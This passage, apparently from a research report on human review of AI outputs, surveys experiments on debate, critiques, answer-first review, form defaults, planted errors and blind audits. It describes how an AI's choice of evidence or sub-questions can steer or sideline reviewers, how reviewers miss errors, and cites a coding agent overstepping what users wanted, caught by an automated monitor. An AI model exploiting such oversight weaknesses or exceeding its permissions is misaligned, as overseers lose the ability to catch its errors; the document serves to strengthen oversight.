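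Two-sided arguments did worse in the DeepMind experiments. Raters who saw two full reports, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", were right on 64.9% of the 280 sentences, slightly but not significantly below unaided raters. They did not over-rely on the AI or benefit from it. This display was by far the longest, so many raters may have stopped reading. Jain and colleagues also had not trained their model to argue both sides.

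Other research suggests that debate helps mainly when the AI systems know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a long text. The DeepMind raters could search the web themselves, which may be another reason they gained so little. Recchia and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kenton and others in which weaker AI models acted as judges. Debate made the judges more accurate when the model they were overseeing was wrong and less accurate when it was right, with no consistent gain overall. Debate looks better in experiments that compare it with a single adviser told to argue for the wrong answer half the time, but few organisations would use an adviser that was wrong so often.

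### Research that confirms the first answer

Perhaps people just need more time and better sources. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of further questions that GPT-4 suggested looking into.

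People were more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. Their accuracy was 73% with the list of suggested questions and 74% without it, no better than copying GPT-4's answers. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to help.

One of the examples shows how checking an AI's answer can reinforce a mistake. Participants had to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry," which differed by one word. GPT-4's answer explained every part of the sentence, and one of its suggested questions was whether the opening words really mean "At the funeral, I". Both options began with those words, so looking them up could not help participants choose. But a participant who found that GPT-4 had translated them correctly might still have felt more confident in its choice.

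Ten other people researched the same questions without AI help and were right 73% of the time. Two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two did worse than almost all of those 106. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held back the best researchers, but the possibility deserves a larger test.

These studies used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current models. A current model would get many more of these questions right, so reviewers who deferred to it would be right more often. Its remaining errors would probably be harder to expose by questioning it.

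### Two suggested answers, or help with part of the task

An AI system can also offer its two most likely answers instead of one. Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini on difficult questions from several fields, focusing on those where the model had low confidence, and reported results for 122 of them. People working without the suggestions were right 28.4% of the time. Those who saw the model's top two answers, each with a short explanation, were right 38.3% of the time, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The people without suggestions could use the internet and other AI tools, so they were not strictly unassisted.

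Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's main answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, although people who saw the AI's wrong answers did no worse than those working without suggestions. But the questions were so hard that people working alone got few right, which left little room for wrong suggestions to lower accuracy. Participants also tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct, so a list of two answers can work much like a single recommendation.

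In a second method, GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine smaller ones, got human help with those it was uncertain about, and combined the results into a final answer. The method did well on some tasks that split naturally into parts, such as looking up several facts. But overall, its final answers were right only 26.3% of the time, slightly less often than answers from people working without suggestions.

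The method failed at detecting deception, getting none of the 17 suspicious-behaviour questions right, while the majority of people without suggestions got nine right. The model had split the topic of each conversation into smaller questions, instead of splitting the question about the conversation. For a chat about gardening, it asked people about gardening and never asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Participants could have answered every small question correctly without affecting the result. Seventeen questions is a very small sample, and better instructions might fix this fault, but it shows that an AI system can limit a reviewer's influence just by choosing what to ask.

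### Critiques that look for errors

An AI system can criticize an answer instead of defending it. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 OpenAI researchers followed with CriticGPT, a model that looked for bugs in AI-written code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but reported some that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT made fewer false reports than it did alone, but Jain and colleagues note that the combination did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

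A more sensitive critic usually raises more false alarms, and these make up a larger share of all alarms as the AI under review improves. Suppose a critic flags 90% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, it raises 90 real alarms and 90 false ones. If only 20 are wrong, a reviewer who trusted every alarm would fix 18 errors and reject 98 good outputs.

A critique therefore also steers the reviewer, but toward rejection. This helps if the reviewer's main failing is approving too much, as with the testers who let most of a coding agent's dangerous commands through. It isn't worth it if an engineer loses an hour to each false alarm. Requiring the critic to point to the faulty line or the conflicting source gives the reviewer something to check, which should make false alarms quicker to dismiss.

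Later work has not settled whether such methods beat simpler ones. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method did better than just showing people a frontier model's answer and argument. In the DeepMind study, showing evidence came close, but its overall advantage over showing the verdict with reasoning was not statistically significant.

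### When hiding the verdict costs accuracy

The strongest reason to show the verdict is that the AI may be much more accurate than the reviewer. On the 1,638 sentences where the DeepMind model was more than 62% confident, it was right about 92% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided raters was right about 82% of the time. Hiding the verdict on these sentences and using the raters' answers instead would add about 165 errors.

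The rates in the first table give a rough idea of when showing the verdict helps. If the AI is right on a share p of the sentences, raters who see only evidence are right on 0.793p + 0.64(1 − p), and raters who also see the reasoning and verdict are right on 0.86p + 0.45(1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 74%. At the AI's actual accuracy of 87.7%, raters would score about 81% with the verdict and 77% without it. This assumes that people respond to help on easy sentences as they did on the 280 hard ones, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

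But the AI alone scores 87.7%. If average accuracy is all that matters, an organisation in this position should use the AI's verdicts directly and save its reviewers for other work. Showing the verdict makes most sense when a person has to make the decision, as a doctor does. The dermatology physicians described earlier became much more accurate after seeing the AI's answers, even though some of those answers misled them.

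*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from an online fact-checking experiment. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest, along with its full prediction. However, showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the gain from dividing the cases this way.

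In practice, this differs little from the advice to show only evidence, though the two appear to conflict. In both experiments, most of the benefit came from letting the AI handle the cases it was sure of. On the remaining cases, showing the verdict brought little or no overall gain, and in the DeepMind experiments it lowered the catch rate. An organisation that wants independent labels or a check on the AI therefore loses little by leaving the verdict out.

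### Evidence that leans toward the verdict

The AI can still influence reviewers when its verdict is hidden, because it chooses the evidence they see, and even accurate evidence can mislead if it is selectively chosen. The DeepMind model ran 50 times on each sentence. The researchers kept only the runs that reached the model's final verdict, and displayed the one that a second model rated highest. Raters in the evidence-only group therefore saw quotations from a run that had reached the AI's verdict, even when that verdict was wrong.

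The raters still did no worse than unaided raters on the AI's errors, and parts of the design may explain why. The researchers had trained the model to look for information both for and against a claim. Software checked that every quotation matched its source word for word. The full search results were on the same screen, so raters could find pages the model had left out. A system that had learned to win approval might search less fairly, but these experiments did not test one.

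Simpler search methods can also be biased toward the AI's answer. Irons and colleagues picked the three paragraphs that shared the most distinctive words with the AI's answer. A paragraph that contradicts the answer in different words could rank too low to appear. When an answer combined information from several parts of an article, people who saw only the three paragraphs accepted it less often than people with the full text, possibly because the paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm it.

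Reviewers also need to know where the evidence comes from. Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names so that participants' opinions of the sources would not affect the results. Some participants then tried to guess a document's reliability from its style, and gave more credit to documents with statistics. An AI system that tended to select passages full of numbers could gain the same unearned trust.

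In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring says that people don't account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. He suggests training AI tools to focus on information people aren't already using. For the strawberry sentence, such a tool might skip the pages that describe strawberries as a good source of vitamin C, which any rater would find, and show the one stating that the amount varies tenfold.

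## When should the suggestion appear, and how should the form take the answer?

An organisation that shows reviewers the AI's verdict can still choose when they see it. In answer-first review, reviewers record their own answer before the software reveals the AI's. For a scan that an AI has labeled, the procedure could work like this:

1. The software shows the scan and the question but hides the AI's label.
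2. The reviewer records an answer, and perhaps a level of confidence, and the software saves both.
3. The software reveals the AI's label.
4. The reviewer keeps or changes the answer, and the software saves the final version next to the first.
5. If the reviewer and the AI still disagree, a third person decides.

In reactive dependent interviewing, the interviewer likewise mentions last year's answer only after hearing the new one. This order works when the reviewer can answer the question without seeing the AI's output. A reviewer has to see a draft letter or a proposed command to judge it, so the software can hold back only the AI's opinion of its own work, such as a note that the command is safe.

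### Experiments on answering first

Answer-first review is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgment as a person makes it. Doctors' checklists and diagnostic time-outs are older examples. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three kinds of forcing with ordinary AI advice. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

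In the ordinary versions, participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. In the forcing versions, they answered first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove. The middle column is an estimate based on the other two.

| Help from the AI | AI wrong | AI right | All meals |
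|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Suggestion and explanation with forcing | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

On meals where the AI was wrong, forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people had lost, but they still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing also made people miss some of the AI's good suggestions. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second delay.

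Forcing helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking hard, more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11%. The others' rise from 3% to 6% could be due to chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at spotting the right ingredient to remove.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested answer-first review with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs, each for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

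The software's threshold for flagging findings gives a better idea of how much the flag itself mattered. The software showed the AI's confidence in every finding but added a red triangle only if the confidence was at least 60%. Findings just below and just above that threshold should look much alike on the X-ray. At the threshold, the share of radiologists who reported a finding jumped by an estimated 24 percentage points among those who saw the AI's output from the start, and by 11 points among those who answered before seeing it. The second group had rarely changed an answer after seeing a triangle, so most of their 11-point jump probably came from the X-rays. That leaves about 13 points for the effect of seeing the AI's output early.

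The early display helped only when the AI was right. On the findings where experts were most likely to agree on the truth, radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for those who answered before seeing it. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. If these small differences are real, showing the output early gives higher average accuracy whenever the AI is right on more than two-thirds of the findings, as this one was, though answering first would still catch more of the AI's errors.

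The effect was also weaker for flagged findings that needed urgent care, where it could have done the most damage. The two groups reported almost the same share of these (67% and 65%), while the gap for the other flagged findings was 11 points. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the urgent findings, but they made this comparison only after seeing the results.

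A randomised trial found no clear overall advantage in showing doctors a language model's analysis before or after they answered. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before they saw the analysis and 82% afterwards. The three-point gap between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, since the trial was large enough to detect only a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

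The AI scored 87% alone, so most doctors had more to gain from following its suggestions than from rejecting them. The trial used real AI output with no planted errors, and its average scores don't show how often doctors caught the AI's mistakes under each order. A company that wants better diagnoses and one that wants a check on the AI could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the trial.

Other results are less favourable to forcing. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing methods did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside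 their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. A hand-off may not be answer-first review, though, because the second party may never form an independent opinion.

### Time, annoyance and stubbornness

Answering first seems to take little extra time. Both groups of radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, though working speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when they saw the AI first, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the answer-first instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

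Reviewers may like the procedure less. The radiologists who answered first found the AI less useful, and online workers in the meal experiment rated the forcing versions as more complex. These reactions don't show that the procedure works badly, since the more people in the meal experiment liked and trusted the system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. But employees who find the step pointless may enter any answer just to see the AI's, which would make the saved first answers worthless.

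A more serious drawback is that people stick to their first answers. The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output. Where their first answer disagreed with the AI, they changed it about 5% of the time, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

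Doctors in the GPT-4 trial were much more willing to reconsider than the radiologists. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The form of the advice may explain the difference. The radiologists saw a percentage and a triangle, while the doctors saw a critique of each diagnosis, could ask questions, and had to say whether they wanted to revise their answers. No experiment has compared these two kinds of display, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

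Similarly, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that clinicians rarely switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the AI's answer on kidney cases. Their top three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of cases with AI and 37.2% without it. The figure for the model alone was 77.1%, so clinicians passed up many good suggestions even though they avoided most of the bad ones.

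Experts may also accept less AI advice over time. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts who had started with a wrong answer accepted the AI's helpful advice 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Among those whose AI sometimes declined to give advice, the rate went from 61% to 67%. The gap between the two groups at the end was statistically significant, but the decline in the first group might have been chance. Non-experts found an AI that sometimes declined to advise less persuasive, so this approach does not make all reviewers more likely to accept advice.

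If the AI sees the reviewer's answer first, its own answer can be less independent. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. In a sample of these conversations, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The researchers had told the model to disregard the doctor's answers, but this did not reliably work. A safer design would generate the AI's answer from the case alone, save it, and only then show the model the reviewer's answer.

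### Fingerprints and mammograms

Forensic scientists adopted a similar procedure after some embarrassing mistakes. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A computer search had listed him among 20 possible matches. The US Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that examiners had begun to "find" features in the Madrid print that were really in Mayfield's.

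Linear sequential unmasking, which the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues set out in 2015, is meant to prevent this kind of backward reasoning. The examiner studies the trace from the crime scene and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print or DNA profile. Examiners can still revise their first analysis, but the procedure limits such changes and requires a record of them. This is stricter than most answer-first review because it protects the description of the evidence as well as the conclusion. A reviewer checking figures that an AI has read from company reports could do the equivalent by marking the relevant table cell before seeing the AI's figure.

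The evidence for the problem is stronger than the evidence that sequential unmasking solves it. In 2011 Dror and the biologist Greg Hampikian gave 17 DNA analysts a mixed sample from a real rape case, without telling them about the case. The original analysts had concluded that one suspect could not be excluded as a contributor. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and four found the sample inconclusive. Knowledge of the case may have influenced the original analysts, but the 17 also disagreed among themselves, and the experiment did not test sequential unmasking.

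Breast screening provides more direct evidence. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, and settle disagreements through discussion or a third reader. In some programmes the second reader can see the first reader's decision, and in others the two work independently. Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) compared these methods in the Netherlands by alternating them monthly. Radiologists who read independently found a larger share of the cancers but also called back more women for further tests. Disagreements create extra work in mammography, as they do in checking occupation codes.

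An AI can replace one reader, but the readings are then independent only if the radiologist can't see the AI's marks. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists acted as second readers and saw the first reader's marks, which came from either an AI or another radiologist. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Unadjusted final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, partly because the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers.

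*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of 21 studies, concludes that AI has performed most consistently as a supervised second reader or as a tool for sorting cases by urgency. Eighteen of the studies looked back at old scans and only one was a randomised trial, so the review offers modest support for having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's suggestion.

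### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

The form can make it easier to agree with a suggestion than to disagree. Beck and colleagues tested this with 2,784 online workers, who each checked ten emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from company tables. Half of the workers could reject a figure with one click. To reject a figure, the others also had to find the correct value in the table and enter it.

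Workers who had to enter a value rejected fewer figures than the one-click group. They accepted more wrong figures but made fewer needless changes to right ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for who the workers were and how long they took.

The longer form lowers the catch rate, but an organisation that looked only at accuracy would see nothing wrong with it, and might prefer it because it produces corrected values. The lower catch rate would be even harder to notice with a better AI. In the experiment, the researchers scored each worker on seven figures, four of them wrong. If only one figure in 20 were wrong, accuracy might rise with the longer form even though reviewers caught fewer errors, because they would make fewer needless changes to the other 19.

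Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge whether each figure is right and another correct the rejected ones. Rejecting a figure would then create no extra work for the person judging it, though two people would have to read some of the tables. Alternatively, the form could ask reviewers to click on the cell that contains the figure when they accept it, or the cell that contradicts it when they reject it. The clicks would also show what the reviewer had looked at, but none of these experiments tested this approach.

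Neither a bonus nor early AI errors made a clear difference. Half of the workers could win £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the others. The first three AI figures were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half, yet both groups treated the remaining seven in much the same way. The bonus may have been too small, or the workers may already have been trying hard. Three errors may also be too few to change people's opinion of AI.

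The workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. Some of them had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a favourable view missed more errors and were less accurate overall, while sceptics made more needless changes. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. Still, a team of only AI enthusiasts is probably a poor choice for checking AI output.

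The type of error mattered too. The workers caught 82% of errors that amounted to a typing mistake, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions. The form couldn't give them that knowledge, and it required them to answer "correct" or "incorrect", so workers who didn't understand a table had to guess. Because everyone saw an AI figure, the experiment can't show how well they would have done without one.

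### Answers that are already selected

A pre-selected answer makes agreement easier still. Patel and colleagues (2016) studied a change to the software that doctors at the University of Pennsylvania's health system used to order drugs. The software began to convert prescriptions to the generic version unless the doctor ticked a box asking for the brand. The share of prescriptions for generics rose from 75.3% to 98.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison, but the rise was too sudden for a gradual trend to explain it.

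This default was probably good, because generics are cheaper and usually work just as well. But many doctors presumably had no strong preference and accepted whatever the software offered, so the new figure doesn't show that they had changed their minds about nearly a quarter of their prescriptions. That's fine for a hospital that wants to save money, but not for an organisation that asks for a reviewer's judgment, because a reviewer can leave a default unchanged without making a judgment.

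The veterinary study shows that a default can also distort the statistics. The form started with every finding marked "no". Only about 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who never touched the form would have been right 93% of the time. Participants, who had the AI's help, were right 91% of the time if they saw its output from the start and 90% if they answered first. Overall accuracy on a task like this is therefore very weak evidence that anyone looked at the X-rays. The study can't show whether the default influenced participants, because they all had the same one.

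### Choices for a reviewer's form

The experiments support some features of a neutral form, and others come from professional practice. The table separates the two.

| Choice | What researchers have tested | What comes from professional practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer answers before seeing the AI's answer | Fewer of the AI's errors accepted in some experiments, no effect in others | Sequential unmasking, independent double reading |
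| No answer selected in advance | Defaults strongly affect drug orders, but these experiments did not test them in AI review | Query rules forbid pre-filled answers |
| Equal effort to accept and reject | Beck and colleagues found more accepted errors when rejecting took more work | No equivalent in the query rules |
| Plain formatting | Highlighted AI labels changed annotators' choices, and the red triangles probably influenced radiologists | Query rules forbid added color and bold type |
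| Neutral order of options | People tended to favor the first of two AI answers, but nobody tested a random order as a remedy | Query rules forbid software from ordering options to steer the doctor |
| Room for "other" | Not tested in AI review | Query rules require a way to give a different answer |
| Room for "cannot tell" | AI advice makes people much less likely to choose it | Optional in most physician queries |

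Adding "cannot tell" to a form may achieve little if reviewers have already seen the AI's answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people chose "I don't know" 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time when they could get it. When the researchers paid for accuracy, the figures were 39% and 7%. The advice was usually wrong, so many of the people who didn't know would have done better to say so. It therefore makes sense to offer "cannot tell" in the first step of answer-first review, before the reviewer sees the AI's answer.

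The "cannot tell" option also needs a consequence. The answer is useful if it sends the item to a specialist, but if it brings up a message asking the reviewer to try again, reviewers will soon learn to pick something else. Requiring reviewers to type three sentences when they choose "other" similarly makes disagreeing with the suggestion more work than accepting it, as it was for the workers who had to look up a correct emissions figure.

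Approval and rejection needn't always take equal effort. When a wrong approval could delete a customer's files, an organisation may want approval to take more work than rejection. This would deliberately steer reviewers toward caution, based on the harm each mistake can do. Forms that make rejection harder usually do so because someone wanted a corrected value or a written reason and didn't consider how asking for it would affect reviewers' judgment.

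### Does independence block useful corrections?

One objection is that a reviewer who resists the AI's influence will also resist its good advice, and the evidence partly supports this. Forcing seems to have made people somewhat less accurate when the AI was right about a meal, and the radiologists who answered first ignored an AI that was usually better than they were. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in AI judges rather than people. When a model was told not to defer to earlier verdicts, misleading ones overturned 5% of its right answers instead of 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of its wrong answers instead of 30%.

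But answer-first review only delays the AI's advice, and the organisation can make good use of that advice without relying on the reviewer. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes/no items, the AI is right on 90% and an independent reviewer on 80%. They agree on 740 items, of which 720 are right, and disagree on 260. If the reviewer adopts the AI's answer on only 5% of the disputed items, as the radiologists did, and the organisation uses the reviewer's final answers, accuracy will be about 80.5%. That is far below the AI's 90%, so in this case the objection is correct and the procedure does harm.

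If a third person decides all 260 disputed items and gets 80% of them right, that adds 208 right answers to the 720, for a total of 92.8%. The third person needs to get only about 70% of the disputed items right for the result to beat the AI alone. Even that may be hard, since people often disagree about the hardest items. The third person also won't see the 20 items that the reviewer and the AI both got wrong, and there will be more of those if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

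The third person could also be steered if they know which answer came from the AI. They may side with it, or against it, as the mammogram readers more often did. The software could label the two answers A and B, in random order, and show the evidence for each. It should also show the reviewer's first answer as well as the final one, because a reviewer who gave in to the AI would otherwise leave no disagreement to settle.

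## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers are still independent?

Most review software counts how often reviewers approve the AI's proposals, so the approval rate is usually the first figure a manager sees. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and the reviewers reject 30 of its outputs. At least 20 errors passed, so the reviewers caught at most 60% of them. They may have caught far fewer, because some of the rejected outputs may have been correct.

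The bound is useful only when there are fewer rejections than errors. If the reviewers had rejected 80 outputs, they could have caught all 50 errors or none. Calculating the bound also requires an estimate of how often the AI is wrong. Without one, a high approval rate could mean that the AI makes few mistakes or that the reviewers seldom check its outputs.

### Reading published approval rates

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, which suggests careless clicking but doesn't prove that they miss dangerous commands. If more than 3% of the requests were for commands that a careful user would refuse, users must have approved some of them, but the true share is probably far below 3%. If it is one in 1,000, then out of 10,000 requests, ten are for bad commands and users reject 300, which could include all ten or none. Anthropic's test with paid testers showed that people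 do miss dangerous commands.

The rate also leaves out commands that run without anyone reviewing them, because these don't count as approvals. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Changes in an approval rate are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a rate of 93%. The rise to 97% could mean that the agent proposes better commands, that users have become less careful, or that different people now use it.

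The bound is more informative for the queries in the Kaiser complaint, where wrong suggestions could have been common. In Colorado, 10,900 queries allegedly led to 9,432 additions to patients' records, so at most 1,468 suggestions were not added. If a fifth of the queries (2,180) proposed a diagnosis that the patient didn't have, doctors must have added at least 712 false diagnoses. The complaint doesn't establish the real share.

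### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure the catch rate directly by putting known errors into the queue. Airports have done this for more than two decades with threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener raises the alarm. The screener then learns that the threat was fictional, so the system also provides practice.

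Anthropic's test had a similar design. The researchers changed only the text of the request, so nothing dangerous could run if the tester approved it. Testers caught about 17% of the altered requests early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An organisation that tested its reviewers only at the start of a shift could therefore greatly overestimate how many they catch. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest or had more repetitive tasks.

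The number of planted errors determines how much the result is worth. If reviewers catch 80 of 100, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.078

The true catch rate is therefore probably between 72% and 88%. Organisations usually want to know whether the rate has fallen since the last test. Finding out takes more data because both results are uncertain. The table is based on a catch rate of 80% in the first test.

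| Planted errors in each test | Margin of error on one test | Smallest drop that would be statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | 25 points |
| 100 | ±8 points | 12 points |
| 400 | ±4 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 | ±2 points | 4 points |

With 100 errors per test, a fall from 80% to 70% in the share reviewers catch could be due to chance. An organisation needs about 290 errors in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. A test with 100 errors also can't show much about individual reviewers, because 20 reviewers sharing them would get only five each.

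Real errors are often too scarce for such tests. Anthropic tested an early version of its automated check on 52 real cases in which its coding agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, but with so few cases the margin of error was about ten percentage points either way. Organisations can plant enough errors for a larger test, but these may not resemble real ones.

A test that plants errors among the AI's suggestions can give a misleading catch rate if its mix of errors differs from the AI's real mix. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers caught 82% of typing mistakes but 31% of errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules, so a test with equal numbers of each would give a catch rate of about 56%. If nine in ten of the AI's real errors were of the harder kind, reviewers would catch only about 36% of its real errors. The safest source of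 planted errors is probably the AI's own past mistakes, with their original explanations and confidence scores. An error written for the test may lack the persuasive reasoning that makes real ones hard to reject.

Planting errors also makes them more common, and people are better at finding things they expect to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If an AI is wrong in one case in 200 and the organisation plants an error in one case in 20, its reviewers will probably look more alert than they would be without the test. Planting errors less often reduces this problem, but the test then takes longer. The organisation could also keep planting errors permanently, and the extra alertness would then be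 a benefit.

A reviewer can score 100% on planted errors by rejecting everything, so the test should include outputs known to be right and count how many of those the reviewer rejects. Reviewers who miss 40% of the planted errors may have deferred to the AI, or may not know enough to spot them. To tell which, the organisation has to measure how well the same reviewers catch errors without the AI's suggestion.

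### Hiding the suggestion on a random share of cases

The simplest way to get an unassisted baseline at work is to have the software hide the AI's answer on a small, random share of cases. Managers should not choose the cases, because they might pick easy ones or ones they already doubt.

The AI in the first example is wrong on 5% of cases, and its reviewers are right 80% of the time when they work alone. All the questions have yes/no answers, and the AI and the reviewers make their mistakes independently. The software hides the AI's answer on 500 cases, and the reviewers disagree with it on 115 of them, or 23%. When they can see the answer, they reject 3%. Seeing it removes most of their disagreement, and much of this change could be sensible, since the AI is right more often than they are.

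An expert then settles the 115 disagreements, without knowing which answer came from the AI, and finds that the AI was wrong on 20, or 4% of the 500 cases. (The expert doesn't see the AI's other five errors because the reviewers made them too.) The organisation now has the estimate it needs for the bound. If the AI is wrong on at least 4% of cases and reviewers reject only 3% when they see its answer, they let through AI errors in at least 1% of cases.

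Five hundred cases aren't quite enough to be sure of this. The margin of error on the 4% is 1.7 points, so the AI's detectable error rate could be as low as 2.3%, and reviewers who reject 3% could be catching all of those errors. With 2,000 hidden cases the margin is 0.9 points, and the low end of the range is 3.1%, still above the reviewers' 3%.

Hiding the AI's answer permanently would cause many more errors here, because the reviewers would get 100 of the 500 cases wrong and the AI only 25. To avoid this, the organisation can reveal the AI's answer once the reviewer has recorded their own, and have the expert decide the cases where they differ. The sample then takes extra time but doesn't reduce accuracy. This is answer-first review on a random few per cent of cases, which staff may accept more easily than doing it on all of them.

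An organisation can measure the effect of AI suggestions most directly by withholding them on some cases and planting the same known errors among the assisted and unassisted cases. If reviewers catch 85% of the errors without the suggestion and 60% with it, the suggestion is causing them to miss errors they are able to catch. Reviewers will notice when the suggestion is missing and may take more care than they normally would unaided, so the comparison could overstate how much the suggestion lowers their catch rate.

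### A blind second opinion

A second reviewer can check finished cases blind, without seeing the AI's suggestion or the first reviewer's decision. A second reviewer who sees either one will tend to defer to it. Dependent verification in survey coding has the same weakness, because the verifier sees the first coder's code.

The sample has to include approvals, because they contain all the errors that the AI steered reviewers into accepting. Organisations naturally look harder at rejections, since a rejection creates work and someone has to justify it. In the first example, at least 20 of the 970 approved outputs were wrong, so a random sample of 200 would contain about four errors or more. If there are four and the second reviewer is also right 80% of the time, they will dispute about three of the errors and 39 of the 196 correct approvals. Someone must then sort through 42 disputes to find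 three mistakes. A specialist would raise fewer false alarms, so a small sample checked by a good second reviewer is more useful than a large one checked by an average reviewer.

The second reviewer can be an AI model. In the automated check that Anthropic built for its coding agent, a language model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they couldn't sway the check towards approving a command. The check did worse on the company's test of real oversteps when it also received the explanations and results. An organisation could run such a check on its reviewers' approvals and send the disputed ones to a person. The check should use a different model from the one under review, if possible, because two copies of a model are likely to miss the same errors.

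### Auditing the suggestions

The organisation should also read a sample of the suggestions. The criteria in the physician query rules for titles, formatting and the choice of findings would work for many other review screens. An auditor can apply them without knowing the right answers, and before any reviewer has seen the screen.

An organisation can compare the suggestions that turned out to be wrong with those that were right. If "clearly" appears equally often in both groups and their confidence scores are equally high, reviewers can't use either signal to tell wrong suggestions from right ones.

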